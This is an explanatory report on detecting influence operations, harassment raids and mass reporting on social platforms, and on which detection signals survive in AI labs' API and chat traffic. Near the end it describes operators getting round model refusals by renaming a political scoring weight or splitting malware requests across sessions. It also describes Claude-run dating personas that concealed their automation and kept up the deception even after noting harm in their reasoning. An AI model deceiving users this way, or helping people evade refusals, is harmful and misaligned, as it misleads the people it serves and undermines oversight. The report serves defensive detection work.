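Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour applies when people work together to sway public debate and rely mainly on fake accounts to do so. Investigators do not have to decide whether the posts are true or which side they favour. The IRA's posts included Bible quotations and opinions about policing, so a platform that removed them for their content would have needed a rule against such material.

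Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes two networks that Facebook removed in the same month, one with links to people associated with the French military and the other with links to people who had worked with Russia's Internet Research Agency. Both were trying to influence the Central African Republic.

Facebook's penalties depend on who is behind the campaign. In a domestic campaign with no government behind it, Facebook removes the accounts, Pages and Groups directly involved, including the genuine ones. If a foreign actor or a government is behind the campaign, Facebook removes everything on the site connected to the operation and to the people who run it.

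The policy works less well when an operation hides behind real people. In 2020 the IRA set up a fake news outlet called PeaceData, with fake editors, and recruited freelance journalists who did not know whom they were working for. The journalists were real people with genuine accounts, and one of them also ran political ads on Facebook for PeaceData.

### From one lead to a network

An investigator usually begins with a single account, website or ad and looks for others that share something with it, such as an IP address, a payment method, a posting schedule or an unusual link. This can uncover many more accounts, as Twitter's count of IRA accounts shows. The count was 201 in late September 2017. A month later, according to Fox News' *Twitter executive 'troubled' by reports platform was misused*, it had reached 2,752, and by September 2018 it was over 3,800.

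Operators also make mistakes that connect their accounts, and someone who finds one mistake can search for more. Doppelganger, a Russian operation that built copies of European news sites, sometimes left comments about the war in Ukraine under posts about sport or fashion. Secondary Infektion, another Russian operation, published a blog post on European politics in a forum for Pakistan's civil service.

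Getting the first lead is the hard part, and platforms often got it from outsiders. Facebook removed 17 networks in December 2020, and found at least 10 of them with outside partners or after reading open-source reporting. Going by Facebook's notes on each case, it started from something a journalist, researcher or security company had published or passed on in eight cases. Three more networks turned up in investigations that found links to operations Facebook had removed in 2019. The other six came from Facebook's own investigations of suspicious activity in a region.

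Only two of the 17 networks had more than 200 Facebook accounts. SynchroTrap ignored clusters smaller than that, so it would have skipped the other 15 regardless of how they behaved.

The smallest network, from Iran, had four accounts left when Facebook removed it. Facebook's automated systems had already disabled most of the operation's activity during 2020 as spam or fakery, which limited the harm but did not reveal who was behind it or what else to look for. Facebook recognised the accounts as part of one operation only after reviewing information from the security company FireEye and The Daily Beast.

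Facebook removed over 150 influence operations from 2017 until May 2021, according to its *Threat Report* (2021). ABC 17 News reports that 27 had links to Russia and 23 to Iran, while nine began in the United States. The count includes only operations Facebook found, so if outsiders supplied many of the leads, it partly reflects where journalists and researchers were looking. For example, three of the December 2020 networks were from Kyrgyzstan, and Facebook found all three after reading local press reports.

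### How long the operations ran

The lag is hard to calculate for most takedowns because Facebook seldom said when a network began. It described most of the December 2020 networks as having few followers or still building an audience, but that doesn't show they were new, since some accounts run for years without attracting anyone.

The dates are better known for Secondary Infektion and Doppelganger. Facebook first removed some of Secondary Infektion's accounts in May 2019, and in a 2020 report Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced the operation back to 2014. Doppelganger began around May 2022, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced in September 2022 that it had taken the network down.

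| Operation | Earliest known activity | Platform's action | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian election bots on Twitter | May 2011 | Suspended most accounts after the attack of December 2011 | At least 7 months |
| IRA on Twitter, in English | 2013 | Removed some accounts in 2015 and the rest of those it knew by late 2017 | 2 years to the first removals, 4 to the later ones |
| IRA on Facebook and Instagram | January 2015 | Announced its discovery in September 2017 | 2 years 8 months |
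| Secondary Infektion | 2014 | Facebook removed the first accounts in May 2019 | 5 years |
| Doppelganger | May 2022 | Meta announced its removal in September 2022 | 4 months |

Platforms probably got better at finding influence operations after 2017, because they had hired investigators and knew what to look for. But the operations also differed, so it's hard to tell how much faster platforms became. Secondary Infektion mostly used an account once and abandoned it, which left investigators little history to follow. Doppelganger imitated well-known newspapers, whose staff had good reason to object, and German journalists had written about it before Meta acted. As with spam, the table can't include operations that nobody has found.

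A takedown also doesn't necessarily end an influence operation. Brookings' *How disinformation evolved in 2020* describes two campaigns in Libya with links to Prigozhin, one exposed in October 2019 and the other in December 2020. In the second campaign, the operators added a daily podcast and branded merchandise. Facebook's investigators still found some links to the earlier network, so what they learned from the first late detection helped them with the second.

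### The kill chain and the Breakout Scale

Investigators at different companies often saw different parts of the same operation and described them in different terms. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposes a common vocabulary, the Online Operations Kill Chain, based on the cases that Meta's threat intelligence teams handle. "Kill chain" is a computer security term for the steps an attacker has to complete. Defenders who block one step may disrupt the whole operation.

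| Phase | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Acquiring assets | Registering email addresses, opening accounts, renting an office |
| 2. Disguising assets | Using computer-generated faces as profile pictures |
| 3. Gathering information | Reading targets' profiles, tracking popular topics |
| 4. Coordinating and planning | Training recruits in a private group |
| 5. Testing defences | Posting variants of a banned image to see which stay up |
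| 6. Evading detection | Misspelling the French word "vaccin" as "vaxcin" |
| 7. Indiscriminate engagement | Posting without any attempt to reach an audience |
| 8. Targeted engagement | Buying ads, sending articles to real news outlets |
| 9. Compromising assets | Stealing passwords, taking over someone's Page |
| 10. Enabling longevity | Replacing banned accounts, deleting logs |

An operation may skip or repeat phases. PeaceData, for instance, did not hack anyone, as far as the evidence shows. Many earlier models begin with an attacker studying the target, but Nimmo and Hutchins begin theirs earlier, because an operator needs an internet connection, an email address and usually some accounts before studying anyone on social media. Defenders want to find a pattern in the earliest phase they can.

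Suppose investigators discover that an operation registers accounts through an obscure email provider, gives them computer-generated faces and then posts links to state media. The links are the obvious sign, but they appear only in the seventh phase. If the investigators can spot the email provider and the faces together, they may be able to remove new accounts before they post anything. They can also check their records of other cases to see whether harassers and spammers use the same kind of faces with a different email provider. If so, a tool that detects the faces would be useful against all of them.

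The kill chain covers only what defenders can observe or show with high confidence, so it leaves out an operation's strategic goal. It also doesn't measure whether anybody paid attention. Nimmo had published a separate tool for that in 2020, the Breakout Scale, which ranks an influence operation by how far its material spreads beyond the place where the operators put it:

- **Category 1:** It stays within one community on one platform.
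- **Category 2:** It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading beyond its first community on each.
- **Category 3:** It spreads among several communities on several platforms.
- **Category 4:** Mainstream media outlets pick it up.
- **Category 5:** Celebrities or other people with large followings amplify it.
- **Category 6:** It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

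Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, posted large numbers of videos on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook but typically got no response from anyone outside its network, which would put it in category 2. More than 40 American journalists cited Jenna Abrams, a commentator invented by the IRA, and politicians and celebrities retweeted the IRA's @TEN_GOP account, which is enough for category 5. In May 2016 the IRA spent $200 promoting two opposing demonstrations at an Islamic centre in Houston. Real people came to both, and the confrontation arguably belongs in category 6.

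The scale is useful alongside a measure of lag. Three years of Spamouflage accounts engaging only with each other may do less harm than three months of a persona that reporters quote, so a team with limited staff might reasonably take longer to act on the first. The scale is less useful for early detection because investigators can assign a category only after they have seen how far the material spread.

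### When a machine writes the posts

Duplicate text was already a poor signal for detecting operators who could afford to hire writers. The IRA employed hundreds of people to write original posts, and it paid those who could write convincing English up to $1,000 a month, compared with about $700 for an ordinary employee. Language models produce varied, fluent English for very little money. An operator like the one behind the 2011 election bots, which had thousands of purchased accounts but no original text, could now post different text in a different style from each account.

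Several researchers expect operators to automate the rest of the work. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn of groups of AI agents that keep up separate personas, join real communities and adjust their messages to how people respond. Such accounts would not need a shared script, so a search for matching text would find little. The paper describes what the technology makes possible and does not measure how common such swarms are.

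Accounts can show signs of coordination even when their posts share no wording. In a 2025 simulation, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando and colleagues gave AI agents a shared propaganda goal on an artificial social network. Agents that knew only which other accounts were on their side amplified one another and converged on the same arguments almost as much as agents that planned together. A platform could look for that pattern, but genuine supporters of a cause also share one another's posts and repeat its arguments, so the pattern alone would be a risky basis for a ban.

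Signals from before an account's first post should hold up better. Twitter caught most of the 2011 bots by how they posted, but once Thomas and colleagues worked out the registration patterns, they could flag hundreds of thousands of similar accounts that had never tweeted. An operator with a language model still needs accounts. AI labs have begun to find some influence operations among their own users, but platforms can still see registrations, logins and ad payments, and an ad payment finally led Facebook to the IRA.

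## How did platforms detect coordinated harassment?

Platforms can look for the fake or stolen accounts that spam rings and influence operations usually depend on, but people who gang up on someone online often use their own. One insulting comment may break no rule, but several hundred in an hour can drive the target off the site. The attackers may also have chosen the target somewhere else, such as a message board or a private chat group that the platform can't read.

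Large groups also contact one person for legitimate reasons, such as to protest a politician's decision. In June 2021 Facebook's staff met to discuss rules on brigading, a common name for harassment by an organised group. Facebook's *Recommendation* (2021), the slides for that meeting, says there was no broadly accepted way to detect or measure brigading. Some outside experts Facebook consulted warned that the company would struggle to tell coordinated attacks from spontaneous ones, because a single pile-on can be a mix of the two.

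Platforms and researchers have mainly used these signals:

| Signal | Why it suggests an attack | Innocent activity that can look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Many first-time participants arrive together | Outsiders seldom all discover a small community at the same moment | A popular post sends friendly visitors |
| Comments keep time with a discussion on another site | The discussion may be directing the comments | People on both sites are reacting to the same news |
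| The same accounts turn up at several targets | A group may be moving from one victim to the next | The accounts follow the same subject |
| Many people report one account within a short time | The account may be abusive, or the reporters may be | The account posted something that offended many people |

### Matching comments to a thread on 4chan

On /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous message board 4chan, someone would link to a YouTube video and add a phrase such as "you know what to do". Hateful comments would soon appear under the video. A sudden, organised attack like this by many accounts is called a raid. 4chan could ban users who openly called for raids, so a search for explicit calls would have missed many of them. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) looked at timing instead.

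Hine and colleagues collected the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that 10,809 threads on 4chan's /pol/ board had linked to in the summer of 2016. On 14% of the videos, commenting peaked between the posting of the link and the last post in the thread. Such a peak could occur without a raid, since people also link to videos that are already attracting attention. The researchers therefore measured how closely the timing of the comments matched the timing of the posts in the thread.

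The method, cross-correlation, compares the time of every post in the thread with the time of every comment on the video. If the posts come at times x₁, x₂, … and the comments at y₁, y₂, …, the estimated lag is the value around which the differences yⱼ − xᵢ cluster most densely. Suppose people post in the thread at minutes 0, 5 and 20, and comment on the video at minutes 2, 7 and 22. Of the nine differences, three are 2 minutes and the other six all differ from one another, so the estimated lag is 2 minutes.

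When raiders are active on both sites at once, the lag should be close to zero. The videos with the highest rates of hateful comments tended to have lags near zero. Videos with lags near zero were also more likely to share commenters with another video in the study, which suggests that some people took part in several raids.

Hine and colleagues counted a comment as hateful if it contained a word from a list. This method can't recognise sarcasm, and they did not claim they could classify individual raids. Word lists are also easy to evade. In September 2016, after Google announced software to combat trolling, /pol/ users agreed to replace racial slurs with the names of technology companies. The word "google" appeared on the board at more than five times its usual rate that day. The plan had little effect elsewhere, and its most popular hashtag appeared in only 5 of about 3 million sampled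 tweets on its busiest day.

A bigger limitation is that the method needs a copy of the outside discussion. Anyone can read /pol/, but many groups plan in private.

### Predicting the target

Mariconti, Suarez-Tangil and colleagues (2018), in *You Know What to Do*, tried to predict, when a YouTube video was uploaded, whether it would be raided. From the earlier 4chan data they selected 428 videos with strong signs of a raid. They compared these with 789 videos that /pol/ had linked to without raiding and 14,444 other YouTube videos. Their classifiers examined each video's title, description, tags, transcript and preview image, though nearly all of their predictive performance came from the text the uploader had entered.

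The system achieved an AUC of 0.94, meaning it would score a randomly chosen raided video above a randomly chosen other video 94% of the time. Even so, a moderator would have found about 97% of its warnings false, because only 85 of the nearly 15,000 test videos had been raided. The system caught about 75 of those but flagged roughly 2,400 videos in all, or about 16% of the test set. Raids are presumably even rarer on YouTube as a whole.

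Mariconti and colleagues proposed using the system as an early warning, with further checks before anyone acted. That seems reasonable if a warning only prompts moderators to pay closer attention. Turning off comments, however, would penalise 2,400 uploaders for harassment that other people might direct at 75 of them.

Among videos that /pol/ had already linked to, about 35% of the flagged ones had been raided. Much of this improvement came from knowing about the link, because raids were far more common among these videos (85 of 531). *TUBERAIDER* (2023) later addressed the reverse problem of tracing a raid on a YouTube video to the community it came from.

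### Visitors from another community

Reddit often hosts both the attackers' community and the target's, so it can see both sides of a conflict. *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) studied 137,113 posts from 2014 to 2017 in which someone in one Reddit community linked to a discussion in another. It counted comments from people who had been active in the first community during the previous 30 days but not in the second. It then compared each linked discussion with an unlinked one that had started in the same community at about the same time.

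In the 12 hours after the link appeared, comments from these visitors rose to 8.8 times their earlier level in the linked discussions and 1.6 times in the comparison group. They rose to more than 1.6 times their earlier level in 22,075 cases. Friendly recommendations can also bring visitors, so Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise hostile links, which reduced the number of cases to 1,809. The classifier was about 80% accurate, and not everyone who followed a hostile link was hostile, so 1,809 is a rough count of conflicts, not of proven harassment.

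Less than 1% of the communities that posted links started 74% of the conflicts. Very active members usually posted the links, while much less active members did most of the commenting. Looking only for habitual offenders might therefore miss most participants, but a platform could watch the few communities that kept sending them.

Kumar and colleagues also built a model to predict, as soon as a link appeared, whether it would bring a wave of visitors. Its AUC of 0.76 meant moderators could get some warning before the first hostile comment, but also many false alarms. *Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (Datta and Adar, 2018) inferred conflicts from how communities rewarded and sanctioned individual users. It also identified groups of communities that tended to be targeted together.

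### Sixteen seconds on Twitch

In the summer of 2021, attackers used bots to flood chats on the live-streaming site Twitch with racist and antisemitic messages, which streamers called hate raids. *Hate Raids on Twitch* (Han, Seering and colleagues, 2023) reports 60 raids among 245 million messages recorded in 9,664 popular channels over two weeks that September. The median raid involved 32 bots. In most raids, all the messages arrived in less than 16 seconds, so a human moderator could do little except clean up afterwards.

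The researchers found the raids using a shared list of 1.3 million suspected bot accounts compiled by streamers, who were the raids' targets. Of these accounts, 516 had posted in the recorded chats. The researchers found another 1,067 accounts by searching for nearly identical messages. This method would have missed raids by unlisted bots that used different wording. For privacy reasons, the study also excluded channels that averaged fewer than 100 viewers, although many targets were small.

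Ordinary spam defences could have caught these harassment raids. Almost all the bots had random strings of letters and numbers as names, and a quarter were at most two days old. Han and colleagues argue that Twitch might have prevented many of the attacks by limiting how fast anyone could create accounts or making new accounts wait before chatting. Twitch disabled nearly all the bots soon afterwards, but most had appeared in only one of the recorded channels, so the attackers probably had little further use for them.

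Targets knew about a raid within seconds, so the important delay was in the response. On 14 August 2021, a volunteer developer called Sery asked streamers for examples of hate-raid messages. Within a couple of weeks, his software could check people in a chat against the shared lists and lock the chat on command. Within two months, about 55,000 channels were using it.

Twitch moved more slowly. Streamers held a one-day boycott on 1 September, and WNYC's *Twitch Users Are Boycotting Over Attacks Targeting Black, Queer And Disabled People* (2021) reports that the organisers' main complaint was the company's lack of response. *Twitch to Fight Hate Raids With New Verification Tools* (Apostol, 2021) reports that Twitch sued two users that month. On 29 September, Twitch announced in *Securing your Chat with Phone and Email Verification* (2021) that streamers could now require a verified phone number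 from all chatters, or only from first-time chatters and accounts below a chosen age. If Twitch suspended one account, it would also suspend any others with the same number.

The worst period had begun in July, so Twitch took two to three months to respond, even though it said it had already spent many months building the tool. Twitch did not release its own one-click lockdown for chats until November 2022, more than a year after volunteers had made similar "panic buttons".

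Phone checks work best against bots. In March 2022, people organised raids from another streaming site and carried them out by hand. Han and colleagues think defences against automation would probably not have stopped these raids. Volunteers had earlier joined the Discord groups where raiders planned, to report them, but the raiders noticed and tightened security.

### Reporting the victim

Platforms often rely on the target to tell them that a remark is unwelcome. In one case before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, a Facebook user had called a critic of a Russian protest a "cowardly bot". Facebook removed the comment because the critic had reported it. This kind of rule makes some sense, since outsiders can't always tell an insult from a joke between friends. But someone who wants to silence an opponent can provoke a rude reply and report it.

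In Vietnam, government supporters used mass reporting as a method of censorship. Activists complained about it in an open letter to Facebook in April 2018. An article archived by UNHCR quotes their description of online groups that coordinated reports and celebrated when Facebook took an account down. The Intercept (2020) gained access to one such private group, E47, in December 2020. Facebook removed the group in July 2021 after Reuters approached the company, according to *How Vietnam's 'influencer' army wages information warfare on Facebook*, Viet Tan's copy of the Reuters story.

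Facebook thus took more than six months to respond to E47 after the group was publicly exposed. It had access to the group's planning, which took place on Facebook itself. Facebook also left up many accounts connected to Force 47, the Vietnamese military's online propaganda unit. Cyprus Mail (2021) quotes a company source explaining that these users had given their real names and so had not broken the rules.

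People can use mass reporting to harass a target without posting anything abusive. Meta's December 2021 report, in a passage reproduced by Hack Liberty, describes Vietnamese operators who set up fake accounts posing as their targets, then reported the real accounts as the fakes. The network sent hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. Facebook had long considered reporters' reputations and limited how fast they could file reports, but this network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, some of which may have looked like respectable complainants.

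### Meta's rules for real accounts

Facebook's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour covered networks that relied on fake accounts, but not networks of genuine users. NDTV reports that Facebook staff had long debated whether to act against such networks as a whole. In June 2021, staff proposed a framework for assessing attacks based on who the attackers were, how closely they coordinated, what they did and how vulnerable the target was. If there was evidence that a state was directing an organised attack on a person, Facebook could disable the network regardless of the content of each post.

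In October 2021, Facebook announced in *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (Davis, 2021) that it would remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as dissidents, even if each post would have been acceptable alone. For everyone else, the rule covered objectionable messages they received and objectionable comments on their own profiles or posts. Davis added that Facebook would need extra information or context to enforce the policy. A moderator who saw only one comment could not apply it.

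Gleicher (2021), in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*, described the first removals under two rules in December 2021. The brigading rule bans networks that work together to harass or silence people through repeated mass behaviour, such as commenting. Meta used it against V_V, an anti-vaccination movement whose members in Italy and France had used real, duplicate and fake accounts to target doctors, journalists and elected officials. According to Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network*, members also posted pictures of prominent doctors with swastikas added to their faces. The mass-reporting rule bans networks that use complaints to get an account or post wrongly removed, and Meta applied it to a Vietnamese network.

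The problem continued in Vietnam after both the rule and the removals. Global Voices' *How Vietnam's state trolls are undermining free speech and democracy* (2023) reports that mass complaints still frequently led Facebook to suspend the page of Viet Tan, a group critical of the government. In *The Vietnamese military has a troll army and Facebook is its weapon* (Keeton-Olsen, 2023), activists said the harassment had never stopped.

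### What OpenAI saw

The target of harassment written with a language model has no button for reporting it to the AI lab, so the lab has to detect it from the attacker's use of the model. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes such a case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help against Japan's prime minister, and also had it edit reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", a much wider effort to silence critics of the Chinese government at home and abroad. One of the edited reports mentioned 300 operators in a single province.

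According to the reports, operators posted abusive replies to tweets by Hui Bo, a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. They also created dozens of accounts resembling his so that people searching for him would find the fakes. In another target's case, the user described hostile comments from more than 50 fake accounts and terrorist images sent by direct message. The user also suggested that some false complaints had included AI-generated screenshots as evidence.

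OpenAI's investigators looked for traces of the operation on public sites. In November 2025 they found that X had restricted Hui's account and that several lookalike accounts appeared in search results. They could not confirm that anyone had filed the false complaints, because only X would have those records. They also found a reused X account that connected different targets, as had happened with the YouTube raiders. It had insulted another dissident in January 2025 and attacked the prime minister with the operation's hashtag that November.

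In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help with the campaign against the prime minister, and the posts OpenAI found began late that month. A lab that investigated such a request immediately might have had up to two weeks' warning. For other targets, the warning would have come far too late. One report described operators spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and posts matching that description had circulated in August 2023.

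The posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models, so even a perfect classifier for abusive output would not have caught them. The evidence was in the operators' plans and progress reports. If the operators had kept those out of ChatGPT and used it only to write replies to Hui, OpenAI might have seen only rude comments about a man it had no particular reason to notice.

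## Which platform signals exist in API and chat traffic?

In the campaign against Hui Bo, the false complaints and lookalike accounts were on X, while the plans were in OpenAI's data. Evidence of other abuse is split in much the same way. Of the seven signals that platforms relied on most, only registration and payment data reach an AI lab mostly intact.

| Signal | At an AI lab | Why |
|---|---|---|
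| Registration and payment data | Survives | Abusers still have to open accounts, though they can buy disposable identities |
| IP addresses | Weakens | Lawful business software also runs in data centres, and many ordinary users hide their location |
| Timing | Survives in chat, weakens in API traffic | Lawful software runs on schedules |
| Shared text | Weakens in the output, survives in the instructions | A model can vary every post, but operators reuse their prompts |
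| Social graph | Disappears | Accounts do not befriend or follow one another |
| Victim reports | Nearly disappears | Victims seldom know which model was involved |
| Audience reach | Disappears | The lab cannot see who reads the result |

Some abusers still reuse an identity. OpenAI found that the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. More careful abusers buy a new identity for each account. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts with disposable email addresses and virtual cards (temporary card numbers) to collect Claude's answers as training data. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts, which need no card. Anthropic can now require a suspicious user to prove their identity, which makes each replacement account more expensive.

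IP addresses are less useful to an AI lab than they were to Facebook. A personal login from a data centre looks odd on a social network, but API requests normally come from data centres, because that is where companies run their software. Location is also a poor guide to intent. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Iran or Russia, so anyone who uses it there has to hide their location, whether they want propaganda or help with homework. A shared address can still help link accounts. Anthropic traced one suspicious account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

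Timing is most useful as a sign of coordination when people type the prompts themselves. OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language ChatGPT accounts, many of which were active in narrow time windows. Each account stuck to one technical job, such as setting up a VPN, and unrelated people would be unlikely to divide up their work like this. Timing is less useful for business software, which often starts at exactly the same time every day because someone scheduled it.

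When a language model writes the posts, the repetition appears in the prompts rather than in the text itself. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Writing thousands of separate prompts would be tedious, and the agency's prompts all specified the same output format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article. The lab can see this repetition better than a platform, which sees only the finished articles.

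A lab has no social graph, but shared files can sometimes reveal connections between users instead. At least four people who worked for the media outlets of an exiled Iranian opposition movement used Claude with no shared account infrastructure or visible coordination. However, they used the same AI agent platform, and Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace.

Victims rarely complain to a lab, so most of its tips come from professionals. The research project All Eyes on Wagner pointed Anthropic to a Russian operator in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI's tip about a returning offender led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya. A lab has to search the public web to find out whether anyone read an operation's material. A Turkish company used Claude to build dashboards that credited its fake X accounts with millions of likes and views for one Malaysian official, but Anthropic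 could not verify those figures.

### What abusers tell the model

A lab does get information that platforms rarely had, most directly the user's stated purpose. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude, but repeatedly named their employers, locations and job titles in conversation. To get useful documents, they had to tell the model what the documents were for.

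A stated purpose can also be false. A Chinese user writing a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as a US defence manufacturer. A Russian buyer of German magnetometers claimed the customer wanted them for biomedical work. Anthropic suggests in its discussion of biological research that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, so a monitor that relies on users admitting harmful intent will mostly catch careless people.

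Planning documents are harder to explain away. Journalists needed a leak to read the Internet Research Agency's instructions to its staff, but Anthropic found a comparable document in its own traffic. An operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates used a "master doctrine file" in hundreds of sessions. The file described a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and named the senior officials who would receive the work.

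Many operators also reuse a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation. They have little reason to rewrite one that works, so it can identify them after they change accounts. Investigators call a recurring pattern like this a behavioural signature. File names can also identify an operator, because coding tools often show them to the model. They are easy to change, but people tend to choose names that remind them what the file does.

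A lab can also watch what someone does after a refusal. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists repeated attempts to get around refusals as a form of misuse that companies should monitor. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their political loyalty. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral name and kept the scores. The Iranian malware developer got refusals to nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but had more success after splitting the work into small pieces across later sessions.

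Innocent people reword requests too. A nurse who asks about fatal doses and gets a refusal will probably try again and mention the hospital. A lab may therefore learn more from whether the new version adds or removes context than from the fact that someone tried twice.

### Group detection with prompts and payment cards

SynchroTrap, Facebook's system for finding accounts that act in sync, required data on which account performed each action, when, and what the actions had in common, such as an IP address. API traffic can supply all three. The common feature could be a prompt template, the part of a prompt that stays the same when the topic changes. Software could look for shared templates by removing the names, dates and pasted articles from each prompt and comparing what remains.

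Suppose that accounts A and B each send 12 requests from the same template in a week, and that 9 of A's requests fall within an hour of 9 of B's. Their similarity is:

9 / (12 + 12 − 9) = 9/15 = 0.6

Account C also sends 12 requests. Eight of them match B's and none match A's, so B and C score 8/16, or 0.5. If the threshold is 0.4, all three accounts end up in one cluster, because B links the other two.

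Now suppose that a software company sells 300 restaurants a tool that summarises their customer reviews. Each restaurant has its own API account, and the tool runs every night at 2 a.m. with the same template. In a week each account sends 7 requests, all of which match every other restaurant's:

7 / (7 + 7 − 7) = 7/7 = 1

The restaurants get a perfect score, well above the suspicious accounts. They would also meet SynchroTrap's 200-account minimum. That rule worked on Facebook because hundreds of ordinary users don't upload photos in step all week, but businesses that buy the same software do act in step.

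Using the payment card as the constraint may make matters worse, because it could link honest accounts and miss dishonest ones. A marketing agency might pay for 40 clients' accounts with one company card, while a fraudster gives each of 40 accounts its own virtual card.

Even when a lab links accounts correctly, most of them may be doing ordinary work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian freelance team that was using Claude to build software for a swarm of armed drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance jobs. A lab can use a cluster of linked accounts to decide which ones to examine together, but it needs evidence of what each account is doing before banning it.

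### One script and 29 accounts

Someone in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, used Claude to write fake news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. The operator rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested the same batch through the API each time: 15 headlines, 3 detailed false stories and 15 prompts for an image generator.

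Other software turned the results into audio and video, and a script scheduled uploads to YouTube. The operator targeted rural supporters with limited literacy and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake." Anthropic found matching videos on several channels and sites, but could not identify every channel that carried the output. It found no evidence that the party had directed or paid for the work.

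SynchroTrap might well have missed this case, even though it looks like an easy one for group detection. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which comes to about 100 batches. That is three to four per account, which leaves very little activity to compare. If the operator used the accounts one after another, no two were active in the same hour, and every pair would score 0. The group was also far below the 200-account minimum.

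A lab could drop the timing requirement and match accounts on the template alone. All 29 accounts would then form one group, but so would the 300 restaurants. The content distinguishes the two groups, since the Bangladeshi operator described the product as fake news in both the file name and the messages. Anthropic found the operation through an internal investigation, then built detections around its behavioural signature because it expected the operator to return.

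### A fraud that no single conversation revealed

In the other case, reading the content was not enough. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. It advertised the service as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Claude. The rest belonged to gig workers, who made video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. Users had a quota of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins.

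Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages. That is at most about 94 messages per person on average, which would not look unusual for a chat app.

The system prompt told each persona never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. It otherwise read like the prompt for an ordinary role-play or companion app. A lawful companion app may also want its characters to stay in role, but its customers know that the characters are artificial, and the dating apps' customers did not. Anthropic found that neither this deception nor how the studio made money was visible in any exchange.

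Refusals didn't help reveal the fraud either, because Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still replied in character. A lab could search this reasoning for signs of harm. Here, that would have found only a small part of the fraud, though even a few such conversations might have been enough to start an investigation.

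The older account signals were more promising. The studio got access through Chinese reseller networks, which sell model access through many accounts they control, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. The fraud's API traffic went through a US proxy. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a component that was active only while an app store was reviewing the app. Anthropic has not said which clue it found first.

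A monitor that compared conversations might have detected thousands of supposedly different people moving through the same sequence of stages. Ruling out a lawful companion app would still have required checking the apps' advertising.

### Data that the lab does not keep

A lab can compare conversations only if it has kept them. In one common attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as an example of an attack that is visible only across many requests. The Bangladeshi batches are also visible only across many requests.

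The main retention terms come from the API documentation of OpenAI and from three Anthropic pages: Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Traffic | What the lab keeps |
|---|---|
| Claude chat, consumer accounts | Conversations; if the user deletes one, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days |
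| Claude API, standard terms | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days; flagged ones for up to 2 years and their classifier scores for up to 7 |
| Claude API, zero data retention | No prompts or answers once the reply has gone out, except flagged ones (up to 2 years) and anything the law requires |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2 | Prompts and answers for 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception; longer if flagged |
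| OpenAI API, standard terms | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or safety requires it |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No prompts or answers in the abuse-monitoring logs, apart from images that may show child sexual abuse |

The standard Claude API may retain conversations for less than 30 days. Anthropic's November 2026 documentation states that the API does not retain conversations by default, except for the Fable and Mythos models.

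Those two model families are Anthropic's most capable, but every misuse case in its September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Abusers may prefer these less capable models because their safeguards are weaker. Anthropic still lets eligible customers use earlier models without retention, so the retention rule doesn't fully cover the models in which it has found most of the abuse.

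When Anthropic announced its system for storing logs in the customer's own cloud, it promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready, which leaves a temporary gap in the logs.

Even 30 days of retention is short compared with past campaigns. The Russian election bots on Twitter posted their first coordinated messages seven months before their main attack. A lab that found such a network only during the attack would already have deleted those first messages, unless a classifier had flagged them at the time.

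Under zero retention, a lab still has account and billing records, so it can use much the same account data that platforms used to look for campaigns.

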